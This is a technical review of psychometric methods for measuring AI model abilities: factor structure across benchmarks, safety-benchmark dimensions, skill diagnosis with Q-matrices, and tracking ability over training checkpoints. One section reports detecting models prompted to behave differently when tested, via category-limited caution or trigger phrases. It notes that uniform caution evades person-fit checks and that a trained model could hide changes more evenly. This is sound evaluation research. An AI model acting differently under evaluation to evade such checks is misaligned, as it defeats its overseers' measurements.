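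In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 AI models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, although the fit was poor. The disagreement with Ilić and Gignac is smaller than it looks, because the three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so Burnell and colleagues could have described the same data with a general factor and some narrower ones.

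Held-out prediction is a more practical test because it measures whether an extra ability helps predict scores not used in the fit. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, using the 96 AI model configurations with complete records. Three factors predicted the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work better than one factor did, and they also helped with the other eight. The gain was small. Squared error fell by 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1, and the gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Although parallel analysis found only one factor, the weaker factors it discarded held a little useful information.

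The last step is to repeat the analysis on other AI models, because in a small sample one or two unusual models can create a factor. In the 2023 study, two versions of InstructGPT had reasoning scores of 3.6 and 3.1, while none of the other 27 models scored above 1.04. Much of the apparent reasoning ability may therefore be the difference between those two models and the rest. Splitting the models by developer or release date is a better test than splitting them at random, because a random split puts closely related models in both halves.

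### Safety benchmarks

The case for several abilities is strongest when an analysis includes safety benchmarks, some of which reward opposite behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose calibration of eight safety benchmarks appears earlier, estimated a separate ability on each benchmark and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete scores. They found three factors:

- **Refusal strictness.** AI models that refuse more harmful requests on HarmBench also do so on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). They tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
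- **Truthfulness.** This combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that an AI model should decline. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** This combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, and correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted the multidimensional formula directly to 5,055 items. The table's third column shows their held-out results, converted to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the fit gave to an AI model's actual answer.

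| Number of abilities | Variance between benchmark abilities explained | Probability of a held-out answer | BIC (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 77% | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | – | 68.4% | 582,976 |

BIC favors two abilities, the factor analysis favors three, and held-out prediction still improves slightly with four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion, which seems right. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method rather than a separate ability, because the two benchmarks that share it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight scored by matching text strings.

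A single average safety score is hard to interpret. An AI model can raise its average across HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing more requests of every kind, but it loses some of that gain on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes refusing harmless requests. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging makes the average easier to estimate. With 25 random items, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But the reversed average rewards refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness more than safety. An evaluator who cares about both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones should report a separate score for each.

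BenchMIRT fitted safety and capability benchmarks together, using 100 open-weight AI models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The method found two main abilities without using benchmark labels, and Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose. However, BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Its questions require the AI model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect reasoning errors more than bias. WMDP, which gives credit for lacking dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Stronger AI models therefore look less safe on it, even if they behave no worse.

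BenchMIRT predicted held-out answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumes an AI model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This comparison doesn't show how much the second ability contributed, because a one-ability fit would also beat that method by accounting for differences in question difficulty. When Ai2 repeated the analysis, it found the same two abilities, but it used the same AI models, all released by March 2025. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

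Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than the rest of the benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) supports this finding with AI models from another collection, HELM Safety. It fitted separate factors for three kinds of HarmBench question. The factors for standard and contextual questions correlated at 0.79, but the copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Reporting copyright separately therefore looks justified.

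### Detecting altered AI models

A single ability may describe most AI models but not a particular one. Suppose an AI model of ability 0 takes two Rasch items, with difficulties of −2 and 2. It is about 55 times as likely to pass only the easy item as to pass only the hard one, although both results give the same score. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of answers is, given the estimated ability.

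Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for AI models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. They told models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation, either on every item, only in one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. Person-fit flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those with caution on every item, because a model that is cautious throughout looks like an ordinary one with a higher ability.

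Comparing a new ability estimate with an old one can catch uniformly cautious runs. With a 40-item test, this comparison flagged 84% of them, and combining it with the person-fit check caught 94% to 97% of each kind of altered run. Using both checks also gives an unaltered AI model two chances of a false alarm. If 10 of 1,000 AI models were altered, person-fit alone would flag about 9 of them and 99 of the 990 others. It is therefore better for choosing which AI models to investigate than for concluding that any of them was altered.

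A provider might also replace an AI model with another of similar ability behind the same online address. The evaluator can check for this by comparing individual answers with earlier ones. Using 500 items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct AI models. They also found that one service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, when ordinary variation would produce about 2%. However, all the cautious behavior in these experiments came from prompt instructions. An AI model trained to hide its behavior could spread its changes more evenly and be harder to catch.

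### From a general factor to a general capacity

A strong general factor doesn't establish that AI models have one underlying capacity that some have more of than others. Suppose mathematics, law and coding are entirely separate skills, each learned from its own part of the training data. A developer with more money trains on more of everything, so its AI models do better at all three. The benchmarks would correlate strongly even though no skill helps any other.

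Size is one such shared cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between an AI model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns built a measurement model in which size predicts several abilities and the abilities predict scores. It had no dominant factor, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than observational scaling laws did. That earlier method condenses an AI model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and predicts other scores from them, but Kearns objects that it ignores measurement error. According to Zhu, removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

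Developers rarely publish the size of leading AI models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Both adjustments leave much of the correlation unexplained. If larger and newer AI models really are more capable in general, adjusting for size or date also removes part of what the analyst wants to measure.

Including AI models of widely different ability also raises the correlations between tests. Suppose half the AI models are old and half are new, and two tests are unrelated within each half. If the new ones average three standard deviations higher on both tests, the tests correlate at 0.69 overall. Something like this probably happened among the 591 language models. Their median score on the US history test was 79%, but the standard deviation was 31 points, which suggests that many were guessing while many others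 did well. Nine of the 12 tests also came from a single benchmark, MMLU, so a weak AI model that couldn't handle its multiple-choice format would have done badly on all nine.

Correlations fall when a buyer compares only the leading AI models, because their general abilities differ less. If one general factor produced Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, the correlation would drop to about 0.48 in a group with half the spread in general ability. Particular strengths would then matter about as much as general level, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. Zhu's leaderboard doesn't show how far this has happened, because its configurations still vary so widely that release date explains half the variation in the first factor.

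Experiments could provide better evidence than correlations. Researchers could further train copies of one AI model on mathematics alone and see whether their law scores rise. The existing evidence on training is observational, and not all of it points to a single capacity. Burnell and colleagues found that AI models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning performance acquired by training on similar material.

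### The case for one scale

A single scale can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single capacity. An AI model's results on some benchmarks will predict its results on others as long as the correlations between them persist, and those correlations may come from budgets, data or something deeper. Ho and colleagues' one-number scale predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, and Zhu's three factors improved only modestly on a single factor. When Ai2 ranked AI models by their expected performance on held-out questions, the plain benchmark average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

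Estimating one ability also takes less data. Ho and colleagues had about five scores for each unknown. A second ability would add roughly one unknown for every AI model and every benchmark, leaving fewer than three scores for each unknown. Some AI models had only four scores. If none of those came from a benchmark that depends on the second ability, the model's estimate for that ability would come mostly from the prior.

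One ability is therefore a sensible default for tracking general progress or comparing AI models with sparse records. The analyst should publish the residuals with the scores, since a consistent pattern, like the differences between developers in the Epoch Capabilities Index, may mean that a single score leaves out something users care about. A second ability is worth adding if it improves predictions for AI models from developers or periods left out of the fit, and if the same benchmarks define it when those AI models are fitted. Safety should have separate scores from the start, because an evaluator needs to know whether an AI model refuses too little or too much.

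## Diagnosing which skills an AI model has

A cognitive diagnosis model starts from a list of skills and a Q-matrix, a table showing which skills each item requires, whereas factor analysis leaves the analyst to name the abilities afterwards. The model then uses the answers to estimate each test-taker's mastery profile, which lists a 1 for each skill they have mastered and a 0 for each skill they haven't.

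### Mastery, slips and guesses

Here is a Q-matrix for two skills, geometry and reading Welsh.

| Item | Geometry | Welsh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry problem in Welsh | 1 | 1 |
| Geometry problem in English | 1 | 0 |
| Question about a Welsh story | 0 | 1 |

The best-known cognitive diagnosis model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a test-taker who has mastered every required skill answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and that one who lacks any of them answers wrongly except for an occasional lucky guess. Each item has its own slip probability s and guess probability g:

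chance of a correct answer = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here η (eta) is 1 if the test-taker has all the required skills and 0 otherwise, so the chance of a correct answer is 1 − s when η is 1 and g when η is 0.

Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.2 and the four possible profiles are equally likely at the start. An AI model then answers the Welsh geometry problem correctly. The chance of having both skills and answering correctly was 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. For each of the other three profiles, the chance of having that profile and answering correctly was 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. These four chances add up to 0.375, so the chance that the AI model has both skills rises from 0.25 to 0.225 / 0.375 = 0.60.

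| Profile | Before | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both skills | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Geometry only | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Welsh only | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

A wrong answer to the Welsh problem makes it very unlikely that the AI model has mastered both skills, but it doesn't show which one is missing. The English geometry problem can help identify it. If the model fails the Welsh problem and then solves the English one, which has the same slip and guess probabilities, the chance that it has mastered geometry rises from 0.36 to 0.72 and the chance that it has mastered Welsh falls from 0.36 to 0.22.

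The all-or-nothing rule fits some items better than others. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated 100 skills for 3,811 AI models and gives an example of each. One puzzle about people trading books required tracking events and tracking trades. AI models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, those with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which, and those with neither solved it 10% of the time. This is roughly the DINA pattern. Another item had labels for keeping to a word count and for writing Urdu dialogue. AI models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, slightly more often than those with both.

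Related measurement models relax the rule. DINO requires only one of the listed skills, and G-DINA gives every combination of the required skills its own chance of success. Neural versions let mastery take any value between 0 and 1. They use a small network to turn mastery into a chance of success, constrained so that more mastery never lowers that chance.

### Estimating a profile

For AI models the procedure has four steps:

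1. List the skills, in enough detail to be useful but with several items for each.
2. Label every item with the skills it requires, which produces the Q-matrix.
3. Fit the measurement model to the response matrix, which gives the item properties and a profile for each AI model.
4. Predict answers that were left out of the fit, and compare the predictions with the real answers.

Step 3 becomes difficult when there are many skills, because the traditional fitting method averages over every possible skill profile. K skills give 2^K profiles, which is about 268 million for 28 skills and more than 10^30 for 100.

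In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) avoid listing every combination of skills by updating one skill at a time. For each AI model and skill, they compare how probable the answers are if the model has the skill and if it lacks it, then randomly mark the skill as mastered or missing with the corresponding odds. Each extra skill therefore adds a fixed amount of computation instead of doubling the total. In simulations with 3,000 test-takers, 2,000 items and 30 skills, fitting took less than seven minutes on average.

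A fast method can still get profiles wrong. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, and slip and guess probabilities of 0.3, the method recovered about 98% of the individual 1s and 0s but only about 61% of complete profiles. With 2,000 items, it recovered 94% of complete profiles. These simulations also assumed that DINA was the right formula.

Step 2 is a bottleneck because the Q-matrix can be enormous. The SkillEval study by Arda and colleagues has 9,523 items and 100 skills, so its Q-matrix has 952,300 entries. Specialists could not realistically check them all, and they would have to start again for each new benchmark.

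### Who writes the Q-matrix

For a small test, experts can write both the questions and the labels. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Scores to Skills* for FinCDM, a diagnosis of financial knowledge. They took 70 concepts, such as leases and fixed assets, from the outline of China's accounting exam. Three annotators with finance training each wrote one question per concept, for a total of 210. The annotators agreed closely about which concept each question tested. The researchers then tested 30 AI models on the questions.

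Even with good labels, three questions per concept is very few. FinCDM counts a concept as mastered if its estimated probability of mastery is above 0.9. Under DINA, with the slip and guess values used above and a starting probability of 0.5, three correct answers give a probability of 0.99, but two correct and one wrong give 0.72. An AI model that had mastered the concept would slip at least once in three questions 27% of the time. FinCDM uses a different formula, which models the answers and the Q-matrix with a shared set of hidden skills, but it relies on the same few questions.

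Some of its results are hard to interpret for this reason. GLM4 had mastered 40 of the 70 concepts, more than any other AI model, although its accuracy was only 63%. A version of Doubao with 84% accuracy had mastered 34. Kuang and colleagues attribute such gaps to uneven knowledge, and GLM4 could be strong in some areas and weak in others. But if each question tested one concept and mastery required three correct answers, GLM4 would have got only about 12 of the other 90 questions right. A record that uneven seems unlikely, so the count may partly reflect the fitting method.

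A language model can label far more items than experts can, and experts can check a sample. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for three mathematics benchmarks and 41 AI models. A language model proposed abilities for each item and organized them into a hierarchy, which experts reviewed in full. The final list had 35 abilities. Some were areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others were ways of working, such as solving problems in several steps. The language model then labeled the items, and experts checked a random 10%. The abilities are graded, so the method is closer to multidimensional item response theory with a Q-matrix than to DINA.

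SkillEval relies even less on experts. GPT-4o-mini listed two to four skills for each item, producing 13,276 different phrases. A clustering program merged phrases with similar meanings into 100 skills. Three engineers then judged 780 pairings of a skill with an item, and the majority accepted 83.6% of them. The engineers could reject unnecessary labels this way but could not identify missing ones.

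Liu, Xu and Gu use the text of problems to assign initial skill labels, then use the models' answers to correct them. They applied their method to 903 very hard mathematics problems and 2,765 AI models. They used an embedding program to convert each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, then grouped problems with similar lists into 28 clusters. Each cluster became one skill, so every problem began with a single label. The fit treats each initial Q-matrix entry as 90% likely to be right and changes it if the answers provide enough evidence against it.

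In one problem, the task is to find the smallest distance between the origin and a curve. Its initial label was "range of functions", and the fit added "solve equations", which the solution requires. In another, two quadratic equations share a root. The fit replaced a label about complex numbers with labels for equations and functions. Complex numbers appear in the solution but aren't needed for the answer. These examples are plausible, but Liu and colleagues selected them to illustrate the method, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the changes are right.

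| Study | AI models | Items | Skills | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Experts |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Text clusters, revised from the answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | Language model, with expert checks |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | Language model and clustering |

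### Are these the skills an AI model uses?

A language model's labels describe how someone might solve an item, but the AI model being tested may do something else. It may remember the answer, rule out options or use a shortcut, like the pupil who adds 2½ and 4²⁄₄ without converting a mixed number. Labels also depend on what the labeler sees. Arda and colleagues relabeled 2,470 items with and without the reference solution. The two sets of labels overlapped by 0.37, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.73 for two runs without the solution. Another language model compared the two kinds of label and showed no overall preference.

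A skill label can be useful even if it misdescribes how an AI model solves the items. If AI models that fail some "geometry" items also tend to fail others, a geometry score will help predict their results. Arda and colleagues tested this by comparing each AI model's estimated mastery of a skill with its accuracy on new items that had the same label, after controlling for its overall accuracy. The remaining correlation averaged 0.35, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the labels among items of the same benchmark, so the labels contain some real information.

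An evaluator with this data could have learned almost as much about an AI model's strengths from a table of subtask scores as from GPT-4o-mini's labels. The five benchmarks divide their items into 38 subtasks, and when Arda and colleagues removed what accuracy on those subtasks could predict, the correlation fell to 0.02. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o-mini was given the name of each item's subtask when it wrote the labels.

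Mastery may also be a matter of degree. If an AI model is good at simple equations and poor at difficult ones, neither 1 nor 0 describes it well. The DINA fit by Liu and colleagues shows signs of this. Even when an AI model had every skill a problem required, its average chance of solving the problem was only 0.53, so the average slip was 0.47, which is too high for careless mistakes. More likely, problems with the same label differ greatly in difficulty, and DINA can represent this only through slips and guesses.

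A high slip makes each answer less informative. In the first example, a correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and a wrong one divides them by 8. With a slip of 0.47 and the average guess of 0.15 from the same fit, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 3.5 and a wrong one divides them by only 1.8.

Graded versions avoid the problem but are harder to interpret. In SkillEval, the chance of success depends on the items' difficulty as well as on mastery, so a mastery of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of success. Arda and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for saying that an AI model "has" a skill, and they chose a predicted success rate above 50% on the skill's items. They used it to look for pairs of skills in which AI models with one skill nearly always had the other, but the reverse was much less common. They found 304 direct links between skills at this cut-off, 391 at 40%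 and 209 at 60%, but only 29 links appeared at all three.

Different Q-matrices can also fit the same answers. Suppose every AI model that has mastered probability has also mastered arithmetic. Labeling an item "probability" or "probability and arithmetic" then gives the same DINA predictions, and we couldn't tell which label is right from any amount of data from these AI models. Strong AI models tend to be better at most things, so cases close to this are common. In SkillEval, 52 of the 55 AI models that had mastered counting problems with dice had also mastered a skill involving divisibility, so adding divisibility to the label of a dice item would change the DINA prediction for only three of the 3,811 AI models.

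The same difficulty arises with human students. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write Q-matrices for a 26-item physics test, linking the items to common misconceptions about heat instead of skills. They compared these with an expert Q-matrix using answers from about 614 students. The Q-matrix closest to the experts', written by GPT-5, included 41 of their 76 links and 52 others. Yet the best of GPT-5's Q-matrices fitted the students' answers better than the experts' did. The researchers caution that a better fit doesn't establish that a Q-matrix describes how students think.

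A fixed Q-matrix clearly prevents skills from changing places between training runs. When Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval from different random starting points, each skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For a neural method with hundreds of unnamed abilities, the correlation was about zero, and it reached only 0.10 to 0.43 after the best rotation. But all the SkillEval runs used the same Q-matrix, so any mistake in it would be repeated in every run.

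### Rating each item's demands on fixed scales

Another approach replaces the Q-matrix with ratings of how much each item demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o used written descriptions and examples of each level to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people agreed on.

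To estimate an AI model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers take the items at each level of the natural science scale and drop those with a higher demand on any other scale. They plot the AI model's success rate at each level, fit a falling curve, and find the level at which the AI model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3.

The calculation uses only one AI model's answers and the ratings, so it doesn't have to learn a skill structure from other models' answers, and the estimate stays the same when new models are added to the data. It also allows degrees of ability, which DINA does not. But the estimate depends on the scales and GPT-4o's ratings being right, because the calculation, unlike the method of Liu and colleagues, never uses the answers to correct them.

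The estimates can also mix abilities. An item at level 4 for natural science stays in the calculation if it is also at level 4 for logical reasoning, so an AI model that reasons badly may appear to lack scientific knowledge. Dropping those items as well would leave too few, because only 3,785 items remained for natural science under the existing rule, and the scale for understanding other people's beliefs and intentions had about 300.

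Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 AI models to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the items' text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

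This is good evidence that the ratings contain information that transfers between benchmarks. It is weaker evidence for the 18 ability estimates, because the prediction program uses the ratings, not the estimates. Six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set.

### Do skill profiles predict better than a single ability?

FinCDM reports the highest AUC of the four skill-profile studies, 0.987. But Kuang and colleagues calculated it from the same answers they had used for fitting, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict new answers.

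The mathematics study by Zhang and colleagues did use unseen items. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 when the abilities came from one benchmark and the items from another, while the single-ability baseline scored 0.500. The baseline was bound to score 0.500 because the researchers gave all unseen items the same difficulty, so it predicted the same chance of success on every item for a given AI model. A skill profile can still predict more success on algebra items than on geometry items. The result shows that labels help to identify harder items, but not that 35 abilities describe an AI model better than one.

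SkillEval has the most informative comparison, between a 2PL with one ability and a skill profile. When the researchers hid some answers but kept every item in the fit, the 2PL reached an AUC of 0.862 and the profile reached 0.817. On items left out of the fit, the profile reached 0.722, while the 2PL could make no predictions because it had no difficulty estimates for them. A neural method with unnamed abilities reached about 0.75 on these items.

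Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of abilities, because the 2PL estimated each item's difficulty from thousands of answers, whereas SkillEval estimated it from the item's text. To test whether a profile of several abilities helps, researchers could combine a single-ability model with the same kind of text-based difficulty estimates, as Truong and colleagues did for adaptive testing.

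Another SkillEval result suggests that the profile would add little. Arda and colleagues predicted which items 200 new AI models would get right, starting with the same average profile for every model. Before they saw any of a model's answers, their predictions had an average AUC of 0.68. After 7,618 answers, it was 0.69. Nearly all of their success came from knowing which items are hard for AI models in general.

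The answers were more useful for predicting benchmark scores, where the average error fell from 9.5 percentage points with no answers to 6.1 with 20 adaptively chosen answers and 4.2 with all 7,618. Part of this gain must come from learning how strong each AI model is overall, which a single ability would also capture.

Profiles have a clearer advantage when choosing an AI model for each question, because ranking them by a single ability always selects the same one. On 1,905 new items, the AI model with the highest 2PL ability answered 61.1% correctly, and the one with the best record on the training items answered 61.6%. Choosing by skill profile gave 65.7%. The profiles could also save money by matching the accuracy of the best single AI model with a quarter of the computation.

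Much of the gain in accuracy may come from differences between whole benchmarks. Using whichever of those two single AI models was better on each benchmark would have given an accuracy of 64.1%, which leaves 1.6 points of the gain for the detailed skills to explain. This choice relies on hindsight, but a user who knows what kind of question is coming could make a similar one from ordinary benchmark scores.

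The profiles also transferred badly to new kinds of task. When Arda and colleagues left two of the five benchmarks out of training, the AUC on them was 0.469, slightly worse than chance. On IFEval, which tests whether AI models follow precise instructions, choosing an AI model by its profile gave 41.0% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for choosing at random and 73.1% for the best single model. Fifteen of the 100 skills had no training items in this test, but most IFEval items involved only skills that had some.

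None of these studies shows that a skill profile predicts individual answers better than a single ability score with equally good difficulty estimates. A profile is still worth the extra work when a decision depends on a particular skill, such as which AI model to use for tax questions or what to train next.

In that case, the evaluator should avoid skills with fewer than about ten items, since Zhang and colleagues found that estimates of mathematics abilities were unreliable with fewer items. The evaluator should also check whether the profile predicts anything that subtask scores don't. The best way to check that a skill is missing, before anyone acts on the diagnosis, is to write new items that require the skill and similar items that don't. If the diagnosis is right, the model should fail mainly on the items that require the skill.

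## Following ability across training checkpoints

An AI model's ability changes during training, so a single estimate can't describe a whole training run. Developers test checkpoints to see whether training is working, to choose between sets of training data, or to find out when a skill got worse. The scores are noisy. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 100 random items has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is often larger than the real gain between consecutive checkpoints.

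An analyst can turn these scores into an ability curve in three ways. All three can use the 2PL formula, σ(a(θ − b)), for the probability of a correct answer, but they make different assumptions about the ability θₜ of checkpoint t.

| Procedure | Equation for ability | Assumption about neighboring checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate test-takers | A free value of θₜ for every checkpoint | None |
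| Compute formula | θ = α + β × log(compute) | Each doubling of training compute adds the same amount of ability |
| Time process | θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where wₜ is a random change | Small changes are more likely than large ones |

### Each checkpoint as a separate test-taker

The simplest procedure ignores the order of the checkpoints. The analyst calibrates the items on other, finished AI models, then treats each checkpoint as a new AI model and estimates its ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested this on six language models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. The researchers ran 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model on six benchmarks, which gave 2,802 checkpoint-benchmark pairs. They calibrated each benchmark separately on 102 other AI models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, selects items adaptively by Fisher information, so the items start easy and get harder as training progresses.

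They measured the noise in each curve as

n/(n − 1) × (sum of the changes between neighboring checkpoints) / (change from first to last)

where n is the number of checkpoints and every change counts as positive. A curve that only rises scores just above 1. A score of 6 means that all the ups and downs add up to about six times the net change. They also measured rank distance, the gap between a language model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another that is meant to test the same ability. Lower is better for both.

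| Method | Noise, 10 items | Noise, 100 items | Noise, 500 items | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Rank distance, 500 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on random items | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Ability from random items | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank distance came from estimating ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in noise came from adaptive selection. Adaptive selection reduces noise partly because it avoids items with low discrimination, many of which are faulty. A random 100-item test drawn from MMLU contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

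The noise figures probably exaggerate the benefit. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a noise score of 23.8, worse than accuracy on 500 random items, although more items should reduce noise. This is probably because the score divides a curve's total movement by its net change. A curve whose ups and downs add up to 40 points has a noise score of about 2 if it ends 20 points higher and about 40 if it ends 1 point higher, so a few runs that made little progress can dominate the average.

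A rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores doesn't have this problem. It was 0.64 for accuracy on 100 random items, and 0.85 for both Fluid Benchmarking with 100 items and accuracy on the full benchmarks. By this measure, Fluid Benchmarking is clearly better than a random test of the same length, but its advantage over the full benchmarks is mostly that it requires running fewer items.

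Estimated ability can also show progress that accuracy doesn't show. In the last 30% of one language model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed about level, while its estimated ability kept rising. The adaptive test was using harder items by then, and the checkpoints were still improving on those.

Estimating a single ability from several benchmarks can hide a decline on one of them. Amber, one of the six language models, became less accurate on TruthfulQA during training. But when the researchers fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore kept a separate scale for each benchmark.

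### Ability as a function of compute

A developer choosing between training datasets wants to know which will work best in a large AI model before paying to train it. The usual method is to train small AI models on each dataset and extrapolate in two steps. The developer first fits a curve that predicts loss (the error in predicting text) from compute, then an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark score from loss. This requires fitting seven numbers for each combination of dataset and benchmark.

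*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replaces both steps with the compute formula in the table, then predicts the benchmark score by averaging σ(a(θ − b)) over the benchmark's items. Once the items are calibrated, only α and β need to be fitted.

Suppose an AI model has an ability of −1 after 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and gains 0.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. A benchmark has two items with difficulties of 0 and 1, both with a discrimination of 1. After 10¹⁸ operations, the predicted score is 19%. After 10²¹ operations, the predicted ability is 0.5, so the chances of success on the two items are 62% and 38%, and the predicted score is their average, 50%.

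The study used 6,612 checkpoints of AI models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. The items were 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues calibrated the items on checkpoints from five of the data mixtures, then estimated abilities for checkpoints from the other 20 using 50 questions per benchmark. They reported a 99.9% reduction in evaluation, but 500 questions across the ten benchmarks is 1.3% of the total. The calibration also needed answers to every question from about a fifth of the checkpoints.

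Ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute on all ten benchmarks. The researchers fitted these lines only to the final checkpoint of each model size because they could not assign an accurate amount of compute to the intermediate ones. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, falls during a run, so a half-finished run is not equivalent to a finished run with half the compute. The lines therefore describe how ability differs between small and large models, and are weaker evidence about how it grows within one training run.

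### Probability scores and Beta-IRT

Instead of right-or-wrong answers, the main version of the method uses the probability that an AI model gives to the correct answer. Beta-IRT, the measurement model for these scores, assumes that they scatter around σ(a(θ − b)) in a beta distribution. A precision parameter φ sets the amount of scatter. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ))

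With μ = 0.5 and φ = 99, this is 0.05.

In simulations with the Rasch formula, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64. Two were enough largely because the simulated probabilities followed the formula with an error of only about 0.01, so a probability of 0.73 meant that ability was about 1 above difficulty. Real AI models don't follow the formula so closely, so two of them would not be enough.

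Truong and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer's text, adjusted for its length, without comparing it with the other options. This score can rise as an AI model gets better at predicting English in general, even if the model gets no better at picking the right option. The estimated ability may therefore combine knowledge with fluency, which could partly explain why it grows so steadily.

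### Where the scaling method works and fails

The main test of the method is whether it picks the right data. For every pair of data mixtures, Truong and colleagues used smaller AI models to predict which mixture would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, then counted how often the predictions were right.

| Benchmarks | Result for Beta-IRT |
| --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, MMLU | About as good as the usual two-step method with probability scores |
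| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful prediction |

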